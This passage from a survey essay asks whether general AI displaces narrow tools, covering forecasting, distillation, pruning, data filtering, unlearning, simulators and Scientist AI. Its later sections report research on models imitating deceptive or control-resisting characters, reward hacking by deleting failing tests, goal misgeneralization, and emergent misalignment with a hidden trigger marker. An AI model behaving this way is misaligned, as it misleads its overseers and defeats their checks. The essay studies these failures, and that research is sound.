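Qiu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of LLMs in Time Series Forecasting*, reply that such tests were too small. They trained forecasters containing GPT-2 on 55 datasets together, then tested them on 10 of those and on seven new ones. In their better design, the version with pretrained GPT-2 had a lower error than both the version with random parameters and the one with no language model on six of the ten familiar datasets and six of the seven new ones. Text pretraining therefore seems to help more on unfamiliar data, though seven datasets are not many. Xu and colleagues point out that the two studies used different procedures and call for a comparison that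 changes only the language model.

A language model is more obviously useful when relevant information is in words. A shop's past sales, for example, don't show that it will close for repairs next week. On Context is Key, a benchmark in which the accompanying text is essential, Chen and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general model, had the lowest error at 0.108, just ahead of their own system at 0.115. The numerical models, which could not use the text, scored between 0.333 and 0.491. The ordinary language model inside Chen and colleagues' system scored 0.151 before any special training. On GIFT-Eval, which has no such text, the same system relies mainly on 13 numerical forecasters and uses its language model only to make small corrections.

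The travel company Trip.com uses a similar division of labour in an experiment on ticket sales for one Chinese air route. TimesFM makes a first forecast, then an agent based on a language model looks up holidays and sales from earlier years and adjusts the forecast. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents*, report that this cut the average error over the Spring Festival from 857 tickets a day to 102. TimesFM had forecast that sales would stay at their pre-holiday level, and missed a deep fall. The agent can choose its own steps, but it can change only the adjusted forecast, not the past sales data or TimesFM's original forecast. The result fits Rezaee's (2026) observation in *The Illusion of Replacement* that language models in several fields often work best when they direct specialised tools.

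### The case for domain-specific designs

Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that no single design will ever be the best forecaster in every domain, partly because different time series have different causes. Mountains and air pressure affect the weather, while government reports and the price of gold affect share prices. A model that accepts any series usually can't use this information, because no common format can hold all of it. However large the model becomes, it then makes errors that a specialist could avoid.

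They also argue that time series cannot grow the way collections of text can. Researchers can gather more text from many sources at once, but they would have to wait a century for another century of monthly inflation figures. In their analysis, the error has a floor proportional to 1/√T, where T is the length of time the data cover, so halving the floor requires data covering four times as long. Measuring every minute instead of every hour adds data points but does not increase T.

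For evidence from practice, Ma and colleagues looked at the winners of several forecasting competitions and at nine papers from finance, weather, health and traffic. These forecasters mostly used standard components and knowledge of their own field, and did not adopt the general-purpose designs that time-series researchers publish. The sample is small and Ma and colleagues chose it themselves, so it illustrates their claim more than it tests it.

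Larger models and more data might overcome these limits, as they did for language. *A Unified Scaling Law for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) notes that in Toto 2.0, a family of foundation models, the larger models forecast better. Ma and colleagues argue, however, that a bigger model with the same length of history is more likely to learn noise, and that adding series from other domains may even make forecasts worse. Aurora's results suggest that related data can make up for a short history, at least within one domain.

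They are also less opposed to pretraining than they first seem. They object to using a single design for every domain, and one of the nine papers they cite as examples of good practice describes a foundation model for medical time series. A weather service could accept their whole argument and still use Aurora.

### World events

Entrants in forecasting tournaments answer questions such as whether two countries will sign a treaty by a certain date. Each answer is a probability, which organisers often grade with the *Brier score*, (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives a treaty an 80 percent chance scores 0.04 if the countries sign it and 0.64 if they do not. An answer of 50 percent always scores 0.25.

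A general language model can answer such a question directly, but developers usually connect it to a search engine. The system searches for recent news, reads it, runs further searches based on what it finds, and then gives a probability. Many systems combine answers from several models or several attempts. Xu and colleagues report that these combinations can come close to the accuracy of a human crowd even when each model alone falls short, provided the models make different mistakes.

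Contamination is a problem here, as it was with the medical exam questions, because a model's training data may include the outcomes of past events. ForecastBench avoids this by using questions whose answers nobody knows when the models submit their forecasts. Other benchmarks test models on past events using a fixed collection of old news, but the models' training data can still contain the outcomes.

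According to Xu and colleagues, experts outperformed the models that ForecastBench evaluated. A system can beat an ordinary crowd and still trail experts. The strongest result for AI in their survey comes from AIA Forecaster, which splits a question into parts, searches for evidence on each, reconciles the answers and then corrects the final probability for known biases. On one benchmark, it matched *superforecasters*, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. Xu and colleagues also cite another evaluation in which leading models still trailed experts. These studies tested models older than the best ones of late 2026, so the experts' lead may have shrunk or disappeared since.

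General models are often overconfident. On prediction markets, where people bet on events, leading models gave probabilities that were too high compared with how often the events happened. Models that reasoned at greater length were more overconfident, because the extra reasoning raised their confidence without adding evidence. Systems that search the live web may also rely on fabricated pages. Still, in a preregistered study, people made more accurate forecasts with an AI assistant's help, even when researchers had instructed it to be overconfident.

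If general models overtake the experts, that will be hard to count as a win over narrow AI, because no task-specific system ever led in forecasting. Earlier automated forecasters were mainly baselines. The general models would be taking the lead from human judgement, which is also general.

Event forecasting is still the best case for D2 so far. The next question might concern a court ruling, a football transfer or a volcanic eruption, so a competitive tool needs broad knowledge. Event forecasting also comes closer to D3 than weather forecasting does, because a system that searches, reads and decides what to look up next is already working as an agent. But its goal is fixed, and its actions can be limited to reading and reporting a number. Xu and colleagues warn that with wider permissions, a bad forecast could lead to a mistaken order or alert. They also find that giving a forecaster more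 agency does not by itself make it more accurate.

### How broad is a foundation model?

D1 makes more than one claim about forecasting, because "foundation model" here covers three different breadths of training data. Aurora was trained on data from one domain, the Earth system. Chronos and TimesFM learned from many domains but from only one kind of data, numbers ordered by time. The models that forecast elections and treaties learned from a broad range of human text, and theirs is the only one of the three forecasting tasks that depends mainly on general knowledge of the world.

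The evidence from weather forecasting therefore supports D1, but in a form that does little to support the rest of the displacement objection. Broad pretraining improved Aurora, but a weather service that adopts Aurora is not adopting a general-purpose system like Gemini. For numerical series, D1 holds only in some cases, and general language models are useful mainly when some of the evidence is in words.

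## Why does broad training help with one task, and can the result be made narrow?

Aurora could reuse what it had learned about wind when it forecast air pollution, and similar reuse happens in most fields where broad pretraining helps. A neural network computes its answer using *features*, internal signals that respond to patterns such as an edge in an image or a word for a symptom. Many tasks can use the same features, so a network that has learned to recognise smoke from pictures of chimneys, bonfires and volcanoes needs few extra examples to recognise smoke coming from a car.

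Broad data also covers events that are rare within one task. Suppose a fleet of taxis passes a burning vehicle once every five million miles. After 100 million miles, its records contain only about 20 examples to learn from, while the internet has thousands.

A pretrained model may also need fewer labelled examples. Rezaee describes TabLLM, which turns each row of a table into text and has a language model predict the missing value. A hospital's row might become "the patient is 62 and smokes". The language model has learned from its training text that smoking damages the heart, whereas a model trained only on columns of numbers has to learn this from the patient data. This helps most when labelled rows are few. With more rows, boosted decision trees, the method behind XGBoost, outperform the language models while using much less computing power. Part of the early advantage may also come from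 memorized benchmark data, since researchers found contamination in four of eight widely used benchmarks for tables.

Finally, combining data from many tasks lets developers train a larger network than the data for one task would support. The loss L often falls as a power of the model's size N:

L(N) ∝ N^(−α)

Rezaee cites an estimate of about 0.4 for α in models of tabular data. At that rate, a model ten times larger has about 40 percent of the original loss, and one a hundred times larger has about 16 percent. Each tenfold increase in size still reduces the loss, but by less than the one before.

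A falling loss does not show that a general model will catch up with a specialist, because specialists can improve with size too. Rezaee therefore looks at the gap between them:

Δ(N) = L_general(N) − L_specialised(N)

If the general model's loss falls from 1.0 to 0.4 while the specialist's falls from 0.8 to 0.2, the gap is still 0.2. Rezaee looked for studies that scaled up a language model and a matching specialist together and measured this gap, but found none.

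### Where a specialised design still helps

D2 is the claim that anyone who wants a competitive tool needs general AI. The best evidence against a sweeping version of it is Rezaee's August 2026 review of 186 papers, which covers nine kinds of data, including tables, networks, molecules and proteins. Rezaee asks whether language models can replace designs with useful assumptions about the data built in.

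One such assumption is that order doesn't matter. A list of friendships, for example, describes the same group of people in any order. Engineers can build this fact into a *graph neural network*, which then gives the same answer for every order. A language model reads the list from beginning to end, so a different order may lead to a different answer. In one experiment that Rezaee discusses, Fatemi and colleagues asked the same model the same question about the same network, changing only how the text described the network. Accuracy varied by 4.8 to 61.8 percentage points, depending on the task.

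Rezaee separates four abilities that people often treat as one:

- Describe: the model can explain in words that the order of the list doesn't matter.
- Preserve: the model's representation of the list still contains the information it needs.
- Compute: the model actually gives the same answer for every order.
- Learn: the model can acquire this behavior from a realistic amount of data and computing.

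A model can have one of these without the others. Rezaee judges that language models can describe the relevant structure in all nine kinds of data, but can do the computing only partially for molecules and databases of linked facts, and not for the other seven.

The word "replacement" also covers several different claims:

| Kind of replacement | What the general model would have to match or do | Rezaee's verdict |
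|---|---|---|
| Functional | The specialist's accuracy | Sometimes, when examples are very scarce |
| Statistical | The number of examples the specialist needs | Not established |
| Computational | The computing the specialist needs for equal accuracy | No |
| Robustness | The specialist's performance on unfamiliar data | No |
| Structural | The specialist's use of the structure in the data | No |
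| Practical | The specialist's cost, speed and calibration in use | No |
| Universal | Many kinds of task without a redesign | Partly |
| Orchestration | Directing specialised models well | Increasingly, yes |

Most of the evidence for D1 concerns the first row, but a company choosing a tool also cares about several of the other rows. For example, TimesFM was thousands of times slower than XGBoost.

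Rezaee also finds that when a specialised model seems to disappear, its specialised part has often just moved. SaProt, a language model for proteins, reads a protein as a sequence of letters. Its developers found the sequence alone was not enough, so they added a second alphabet that encodes the protein's three-dimensional shape. Researchers working on tables and on chemistry made similar corrections, apparently independently. Waymo similarly combines a Gemini-based component with a specially designed sensor encoder.

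There are exceptions. MoLFormer learned from 1.1 billion molecules written as strings of characters, with no explicit information about how the atoms connect, and still beat several graph neural networks. TabPFN, which has no language model and no design made specially for tables, beat boosted trees on small datasets after pretraining on a huge variety of artificial tasks. This broad training helped a great deal, even though it included no text about the world.

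Rezaee wrote the review and chose its papers alone. A check suggested that the search missed about one relevant paper in seven. When a second rater applied the selection rule, agreement was 0.53, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Coverage is also uneven. The verdict on computer code is based on one benchmark, on which leading models scored under 70 percent at predicting the inputs and outputs of short functions. Late-2026 models may do far better.

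Still, the review makes a sweeping version of D2 hard to defend, because some competitive tools need broad data from their own field, and some need a specialised component that training on general text has not yet replaced.

### A skill that networks learned only from broader data

A model that needs broad training may not need to stay broad afterwards. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) studied both when broad training is necessary and whether the result can be made narrow, using small networks that they could train many times.

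Their main task used strings of 64 bits, each 0 or 1. In each of four simple tasks, the network had to say whether the number of 1s among four particular bits was odd or even, without being told which bits mattered. Each simple task had its own four bits, and one combined task used all 16.

This kind of problem is hard because a partly correct solution is no better than guessing. A network that has found 15 of the 16 bits is still right only half the time, since the missing bit can always reverse the answer. There are 635,376 ways to choose four bits from 64, but about 490 trillion ways to choose 16.

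Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on all five tasks together, and 27 of them learned the combined task, most within 200 million examples. They trained another 40 on the combined task alone, and none learned it, even after two billion examples.

The simple tasks probably helped because the network could reuse their results in the harder one. Once a network can tell whether each group of four contains an odd number of 1s, it only has to combine four answers. If the groups give odd, even, even and odd, for example, the total is even. Networks with two layers for such intermediate results learned faster than networks with one, which fits this explanation.

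If real skills build on one another like this, a developer might have to train a model on a wide range of tasks to teach it a single difficult one. That would be a strong argument for D2. But Michaud and colleagues call their task "fairly contrived" and do not know how often the effect occurs in practice. They point out that self-driving cars do not need training on broad text. Waymo's later use of Gemini shows that such training can be worthwhile, but not that it is necessary.

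The networks in this experiment also needed only modest breadth. They trained on four closely related tasks, and it isn't obvious that any other kind would have helped. Similarly, a medical model might need to learn chemistry and statistics first without needing Roman history.

### Copying one skill into a smaller model

Distillation is the most direct way to use a broad model in training and leave much of its breadth behind. The student learns to match the teacher's probabilities on examples that the developer chooses. If the teacher gives option i the probability pᵢ and the student gives it qᵢ, a common measure of the mismatch is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*:

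L = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

The loss is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical, and positive otherwise. For the driving teacher described earlier, the loss falls as the student's probabilities move closer to the teacher's:

| Option | Teacher | Student before training | Student after some training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Change lanes | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Carry on | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
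| Loss (natural logarithms) | | 0.121 | 0.007 |

Developers often flatten the probabilities first so that the student learns more from the unlikely options. They use a number called the temperature, T:

pᵢ(T) = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

With T = 2, the teacher's probabilities become about 54, 32 and 14 percent. The developer flattens the student's probabilities in the same way before comparing them with the teacher's. After training, the student normally runs with T = 1.

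The student's breadth depends mostly on its initial parameters and its training data. If it starts from random parameters and is trained only on traffic scenes, it won't learn chemistry, even if its teacher is good at chemistry. But Michaud and colleagues cite research showing that students can do substantially better when developers pretrain them before distillation. Pretraining on broad data may produce a better student but leave developers less sure that it is narrow.

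### Cutting a general model down

Another option is *pruning*, or deleting parts of a trained network. Michaud and colleagues switched off neurons (the network's basic computing units) one at a time and measured how much the error changed on the task they wanted to keep. They then deleted the neurons that mattered least and trained the network a little more to recover lost performance.

Pruning does not easily produce a narrow model, because one neuron often takes part in several unrelated skills and each skill is spread over many neurons. Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on two separate families of odd-or-even tasks, then pruned as much of each network as they could without losing its skill at one family. A little extra training could often bring back part of the other skill. How closely the two skills were entangled varied a lot between networks.

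An extra stage of training before pruning solved the problem in these small networks. It added a penalty to the loss based on the size of each neuron's connections:

R = Σ_g √(Σᵢ θᵢ²)

Here g is a neuron and each θᵢ is one of the parameters connected to it. The penalty favours solutions that use few neurons, so the network concentrated the wanted skill in fewer places and lost the rest. Afterwards, the researchers could not recover the unwanted skill at any level of pruning.

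They also compared pruning with distillation on more realistic tasks, such as recognising handwritten even digits with at least 97 percent accuracy. On this task, pruning a larger network needed less data than distillation for a given size, and it was the only method that worked reliably with fewer than 25 neurons in the network's inner layers.

The other task was to predict Python code. The researchers pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a general language model with about a billion parameters, and compared the result with models they trained from scratch or distilled from a larger Llama model. Pruning again needed much less data to reach the same accuracy at a given model size. The pruned models had an advantage because they started with Llama's trained parameters, whereas the distilled models started with random ones. The comparison is useful for someone who already has a general model, but Michaud and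 colleagues call their conclusion tentative because they did not fully tune each method.

Pruning a model this way may not make it narrow. After enough repair training, deleting neurons at random worked about as well as deleting the ones that seemed least relevant to Python, so the method had not found a set of "Python neurons" to keep. Michaud and colleagues also did not test what else the pruned language models could still do. The models were smaller and good at Python, but they may also have kept some ability in subjects unrelated to programming.

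The paper ends by describing two ways general models might work. If a model's intelligence is a large collection of separate skills, developers should be able to copy out the ones they want. If it comes from a single general method of solving problems, a narrow model of equal strength may be difficult to make. The second possibility resembles Ngo's suggestion that several kinds of generality have a common source, and it would strengthen D2 considerably. The experiments do not show which is right.

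### Leaving a subject out of the training data

Developers can also remove a subject they consider dangerous, rather than try to extract one skill. The most thorough way is to keep it out of the training data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this with knowledge related to biological weapons, using a public set of questions as a proxy for the dangerous information.

They checked every document against a list of relevant terms. In the stricter version, they removed every document containing at least two of the terms, about 8 percent of the pretraining collection. In the milder version, they used a small language model to review the flagged documents in the last stage of training and put the harmless ones back. Filtering added less than 1 percent to the computing needed for training.

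O'Brien and colleagues then trained 6.9-billion-parameter models with and without the filter. The filtered models did no better than chance on the test that was hardest to pass by guessing. They showed no noticeable loss in general knowledge, common sense or reading.

The filtered models also learned little when the researchers trained them further on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, over 10,000 steps. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after pretraining, had failed after less than a tenth as much training. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not much for someone with serious resources. They think collecting suitable text may be a bigger obstacle, since the dataset and tests they used cost over $200,000 to make.

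A filtered model can still use dangerous information if someone puts it in the prompt or a search tool finds it. The models tested were also small by current standards, and the tests used multiple-choice questions, which measure knowledge rather than practical ability.

Filtering seems to work better on knowledge than on behavior, which is the most important weakness for the sufficiency claim. Other researchers removed offensive and harmful text from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise facts come from a small number of documents, whereas a tendency to be rude or to comply with harmful requests needs no precise knowledge and can emerge from many sources. If they are right, filtering may keep a model from learning about a particular germ but is less likely to prevent the deception that Marcus worries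 about, and N2 depends on preventing both.

Filtering also solves a different problem from the one D2 raises. O'Brien and colleagues removed one subject and kept nearly everything else, which leaves a general model with a gap in its knowledge. A developer who wanted a narrow model would have to filter out nearly everything except one subject, and would lose much of the breadth that made the pretraining useful.

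### Making a model forget

*Unlearning* is meant to remove an ability after the model has acquired it, so developers could in principle get the benefit of broad data first. O'Brien and colleagues tested a method called circuit breaking, which trains small additions to the network so that the network's internal activity stays the same on harmless text but is scrambled on text about the unwanted subject.

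In ordinary use, circuit breaking worked about as well as filtering. Unlike filtering, it also made it hard for a model to use dangerous information even when the answer was in the prompt. The two methods together were therefore a better defence than either alone, although no combination stopped every attack.

But further training quickly undid the forgetting, even when the new text was ordinary Wikipedia articles unrelated to biology. A hospital that fine-tuned such a model on its own records might restore the missing ability by accident. The filtered models did not regain the ability as quickly.

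O'Brien and colleagues quote an explanation by Jain and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over an ability without removing it. Other unlearning methods have had similar trouble, and some also damage abilities that developers want to keep. It is also hard to tell from a model's answers whether it has lost knowledge or only stopped showing it.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and hacking

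In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot tried to limit a dangerous ability, hacking, in a much larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has nearly three trillion parameters. Moonshot announced it as an *open-weight* model, which other people can download and run themselves, and promised to publish the parameters by 4 November. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the company removed material on cyberattacks from the training data and from the practice environments it used for reinforcement learning, but kept general coding.

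According to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, the company compared several models on its own test of exploiting real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |

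The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent. But they removed only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3. Most of the new hacking ability came from training Moonshot had kept.

One possible reason is that the filtering came late. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more training, and The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the filtering took place during reinforcement learning and "mid-training", a stage after the main pretraining. Kimi K3.1 Pro therefore probably retained whatever Kimi K3 had learned about attacks from its original data.

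The subject itself may matter more. O'Brien and colleagues filtered out facts, such as specific laboratory findings, that a model cannot easily work out from general knowledge. Hacking, by contrast, depends heavily on understanding how programs work and noticing where they go wrong, skills a good programmer also needs. Moonshot wanted an excellent coding model, so it could not remove them.

Moonshot's stated aim was also limited. It did not want an open model to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and it says Kimi K3.1 Pro remains behind the best closed models. The cuts may have been enough by that standard, but they are still discouraging for anyone who hopes to keep a strong general skill while removing a dangerous use of it.

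### Incapable or merely unused?

A general model in a narrow product may be unable to do other tasks, or it may be able to do them but never be asked to. Customers can't tell these cases apart, but the difference matters once someone copies the model, removes the surrounding software or trains it further.

One way to tell whether a model really lacks an ability is to measure how much training it takes to restore it. If a model can learn chemistry in a few hundred steps, its ignorance was superficial. If teaching it chemistry takes as much training as teaching a new network of the same size, it is as narrow as a task-specific system where chemistry is concerned. O'Brien and colleagues note that several researchers want developers to use this kind of evidence when arguing that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous ability.

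By this measure, a fine-tuned model such as MedGemma is narrow mostly in how it is used, since it kept nearly all its general ability. Unlearning hides an ability but doesn't reliably remove it. Filtering a subject out of the training data can leave a model lastingly ignorant of it, at least if the model is small. Pruning might produce a narrow model, but we can't tell whether it has from the network's size or its score on the wanted task.

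A small student model that starts from random parameters and learns only from one task is the most likely to be incapable of anything else. If it also outputs only steering and braking, its owner cannot get chemistry answers from it without rebuilding part of the network. A driving model made this way could benefit from a general teacher and still have little general ability. D2 would then be true of the company's laboratory but not of the car.

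Narrowing a model works less well as its task gets broader. A model that reads tissue slides can probably do without most of what a general model knows. One that answers any question a doctor types needs a good command of language and a lot of science, so a developer can remove much less. A tool for forecasting wars, court rulings and elections has to know about nearly everything people do. Narrowing its knowledge would make its forecasts worse, though its owner can still restrict what it is allowed to do.

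## Does broad pretraining make a model an agent?

If a tool has to keep its broad knowledge, its safety must come from limits on what it can do or tends to do. D3 implies that such limits will not last, because general AI is a general agent or soon becomes one. That could be true either because pretraining itself gives a model goals, or because it leaves the model without goals but so close to an agent that a developer would need to add very little.

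### Predicting characters without sharing their aims

The internet is full of text by and about people who want things, so a model can't predict that text well without predicting goal-directed behavior. In *Simulators* (2022), the pseudonymous researcher janus argued that the model does not acquire those goals itself. janus compares a pretrained model to the laws of physics, which apply to everything regardless of anyone's goals, and calls the model a *simulator* and the characters in its text *simulacra*. If a prompt describes a smuggler, the model may generate a plan to bribe someone and cross the border. If the story then turns to a customs officer, the same model will generate a plan to catch the smuggler.

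janus calls the general principle the *prediction orthogonality thesis*. It holds that a model trained to predict can simulate agents with any goals, and with any degree of skill up to the limit of its own.

The main argument that broad pretraining does not make a model an agent comes from how pretraining works. An agent that valued accurate prediction would have reasons to steer conversations toward predictable topics, to improve itself and to stop people from switching it off. But during pretraining a model never produces text whose consequences affect its loss, so nothing rewards it for doing these things. Much of the data also has little to do with goals, such as the year in a timestamp. The rest involves people who have conflicting goals and often pursue them badly.

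This is about what pretraining rewards, which may differ from what a network ends up computing. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) list several things a language model could be internally, such as a loose collection of rules of thumb, a predictive model of the world, or a deceptive agent that only appears to predict. They think pretraining is relatively unlikely to produce a deceptive agent, but would still want to inspect the model's internal workings.

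A model also doesn't need goals to do harm. If software carries out the smuggler's plan, real officials receive bribes, even if only a fictional character "wanted" them to. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) warn that a model that can imitate almost anyone can imitate someone who would lie or resist control, and that it may infer such a character from a prompt that never mentions one. Developers can't anticipate every prompt, so they can't be sure which characters the model will imitate.

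### What could go wrong with a pure predictor?

Hubinger and colleagues also ask what could go wrong if a model is only a predictor. On their account, such a model uses the prompt as evidence to infer what kind of world would contain that text, then predicts how the text continues.

Given the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", GPT-3.5 wrote that there was no single solution, as a real document with that title probably would. When the same title was presented as a technical report from ARC, an AI safety research group, the model at least appeared to attempt a solution. A user therefore gets what the model predicts such a document would contain, which may be worse than the best answer it could give.

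The answer may also be more dangerous. Suppose AI systems write 1 percent of all research papers, and one in 100 of their papers is brilliant, compared with one in 100,000 human papers. Out of 10 million papers, AI systems would have written 1,000 brilliant ones and humans 99. A model asked to predict a brilliant paper should then assign about a 91 percent probability that an AI wrote it. If the model also predicts that some advanced AI systems are deceptive, its output could be a prediction of what one of them would write to manipulate the reader.

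Hubinger and colleagues saw a mild sign of this when GPT-3.5 ended an article about the future of AI by attributing it to "an AI writer", though they caution that the model's later training may have encouraged the attribution. They advise prompting for work by humans in circumstances where advanced AI is unlikely to exist. But a prompt can only supply evidence of those circumstances, such as a date or a web address, and that evidence may be too weak to change the model's prediction.

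They still considered careful prompting of predictive models the safest known way to get human-level or slightly superhuman work out of AI. The danger they describe grows as requests become more extraordinary, so it matters less for most narrow tools. For example, many radiologists can describe a scan, so there is no reason to think a superintelligence wrote an ordinary report.

### Bengio's Scientist AI

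Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks, wants to build an AI system that is as broad as a general model but is not an agent. Bengio and colleagues hold that dangerous agency requires intelligence, *affordances* (ways of acting on the world) and goal-directedness, and that removing any one of these should prevent most ways of losing control. A driverless car, for example, has a goal and can act on the world, but its intelligence covers only driving. They think such narrow agents, including those distilled from a general model, might be safe to run, although several narrow systems could still collude. Their *Scientist AI* would keep the intelligence but have no goals, and its only permitted action would be to state a probability.

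One part of the system generates theories that could explain the data, and another uses those theories to answer questions. For a question X and data D, the probability of an answer Y is an average over the theories T:

P(Y | X, D) = Σ_T P(Y | X, T) · P(T | D)

A theory gets more weight if it fits the data well and is short. Each extra bit needed to write it down halves its initial weight, so ten extra bits divide that weight by 1,024. Bengio and colleagues expect this to lower the weight of any theory that contains a hidden agenda, because the agenda would take many bits to describe.

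Averaging also makes the system cautious. Suppose two theories explain the evidence about a new drug equally well. The drug is harmless according to one and has a 10 percent chance of causing liver failure according to the other. The system should estimate the risk at 5 percent, whereas a system that had settled on the first theory would report no danger.

The system's training data would distinguish "someone wrote X" from "X is true" to keep the system from imitating people. If the data included a boast or a threat, the system would have to explain why its author wrote it, but would have no reason to copy it.

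*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026) gives a formal safety argument for the part of an AI system that makes predictions. The design must ensure that the consequences of releasing a prediction never feed back into training. janus had noticed that ordinary pretraining has roughly this property. The paper proves, under its assumptions, that training has only a small chance of producing a predictor that is dangerous in its own right. To cause a catastrophe, such a predictor would have to understate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. Such patterns are rare among all possible errors, and the training does not favour them.

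As a rough illustration, suppose a disaster required 20 separate understatements, each with an independent one-in-ten chance. All 20 would occur together once in 10²⁰ cases. This conclusion is much weaker if the errors have a common cause, so it depends heavily on whether the assumptions hold for a real network.

The proof does not cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse. It also relies on software that sorts raw text into claims and facts, and Bengio and colleagues give requirements for that software but no finished algorithm. Later that month LawZero (2026), the nonprofit Bengio founded to develop Scientist AI, announced that Nvidia had donated computing resources to train and evaluate the system's core components at scale, so the idea's main practical test was still to come.

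*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* objects that a successful Scientist AI would run into the same alignment failures as an agent. It also questions how an AI could predict the world without being able to model itself. The second point is a good one, because a widely used predictor would affect the events it predicts. If it forecast that a bank would fail, depositors might withdraw their money and make the forecast come true. A forecast that the bank would survive might also come true, so accuracy alone does not determine which forecast to give.

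In 2025, Bengio and colleagues suggested asking the system about an imaginary world in which its answer has no effect. The predictor in the 2026 paper may forecast the effects of its own answers, and its safety depends on training that gives it no incentive to cause particular effects.

In a 2026 interview with Wiblin, Bengio conceded that the world is demanding and building agents with goals. He suggested that, in the short term, a non-agentic predictor could improve the monitors that companies place around those agents. *AI Safety* (2026) describes this arrangement. For example, an agent might propose installing a software patch, and the predictor would estimate the likely consequences. If Scientist AI works, it will show that a very capable and general system need not be an agent, even if people use it mainly to supervise agents.

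### What reinforcement learning adds

After pretraining, developers train commercial models to do more than predict. Time's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy*, from June 2025, explains how developers used reinforcement learning first to make chatbots helpful and then to make models better at acting. To improve how models act, developers set problems with checkable answers, such as coding tasks, and reward the series of actions that leads to a solution. During 2024, the best score on one test of real software problems rose from 2 percent to 71.7 percent.

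Suppose a model makes eight attempts to repair a program, each consisting of dozens of commands, and two of the repaired programs pass their tests. A success earns a reward r of 1 and a failure earns 0, so the average reward r̄ is 0.25. A simple version of the method gives each attempt a weight:

A = r − r̄

The two successful attempts get a weight of +0.75 each and the six failed attempts get −0.25 each. Training makes every command in the successful attempts more likely and every command in the failed ones less likely, in proportion to these weights. A command near the beginning can therefore get credit for a result that came hours later, which cannot happen in pretraining. Over many tasks, the model learns habits that help with long tasks in general, such as making a plan, checking its work and trying again after an error.

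The goal changes from task to task, so this mainly trains an ability to pursue whatever goal the prompt contains. It can also teach unintended habits. If a model can pass the tests by deleting the ones that fail, training will reward the deletion. Bengio and colleagues call this *goal misspecification*, because the developers rewarded something other than what they wanted. They also warn of *goal misgeneralization*, in which a model behaves as intended throughout training but has learned a different goal that shows only in new situations.

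Broad pretraining makes this training much easier. A network with random parameters would almost never repair a program. All eight attempts would earn 0, so each would get a weight of 0 and the network would learn nothing. A pretrained model that succeeds even once in 100 attempts gives the developer something to reinforce. Broad pretraining is therefore a large part of what makes *general* agents practical to train, though it does not itself amount to agency.

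Reinforcement learning does not require breadth, however. AlphaGo and Waymo's driving model were both trained partly with reinforcement learning, but they pursue goals only on a Go board or a road.

### Training on one task can change behavior on others

Fine-tuning a general model for one purpose can affect how it behaves on unrelated subjects. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with code and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw without mentioning it. The researchers then asked the model questions that had nothing to do with programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world.

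On eight questions selected for the main demonstration, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time. For example, it wrote that AI should enslave humans and gave dangerous advice to a bored user. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions. On a larger set of questions chosen in advance, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 6 percent of the time.

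Two variations help explain the result. In one, the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The assistant's code was the same, but the model trained on these examples did not behave badly on other subjects. The flaws apparently mattered less than what they implied about the assistant's intentions. In the other, the examples contained flawed code only when the prompt included a particular marker. The resulting model gave misaligned answers almost only when the marker was present, so anyone who tested it without the marker would have missed the problem.

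Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) got a larger effect in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. Up to 40 percent of the models' answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. The answers were coherent 99 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent in earlier work that used insecure code. The effect appeared in three families of models and in a model with only half a billion parameters.

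The leading explanation, which resembles janus's account of simulators, is that pretraining teaches a model to produce many characters and fine-tuning on bad advice makes one kind more likely everywhere. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI found a feature inside GPT-4o that was active on text from morally dubious characters. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthened this feature, and strengthening it directly made an ordinary model misbehave. Further fine-tuning on a few hundred good examples was enough to restore normal behavior.

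In follow-up work, Turner's group confined the bad advice to medicine by penalising changes in the model's answers on other subjects. Without the penalty, training produced the general change, which fitted the data more efficiently.

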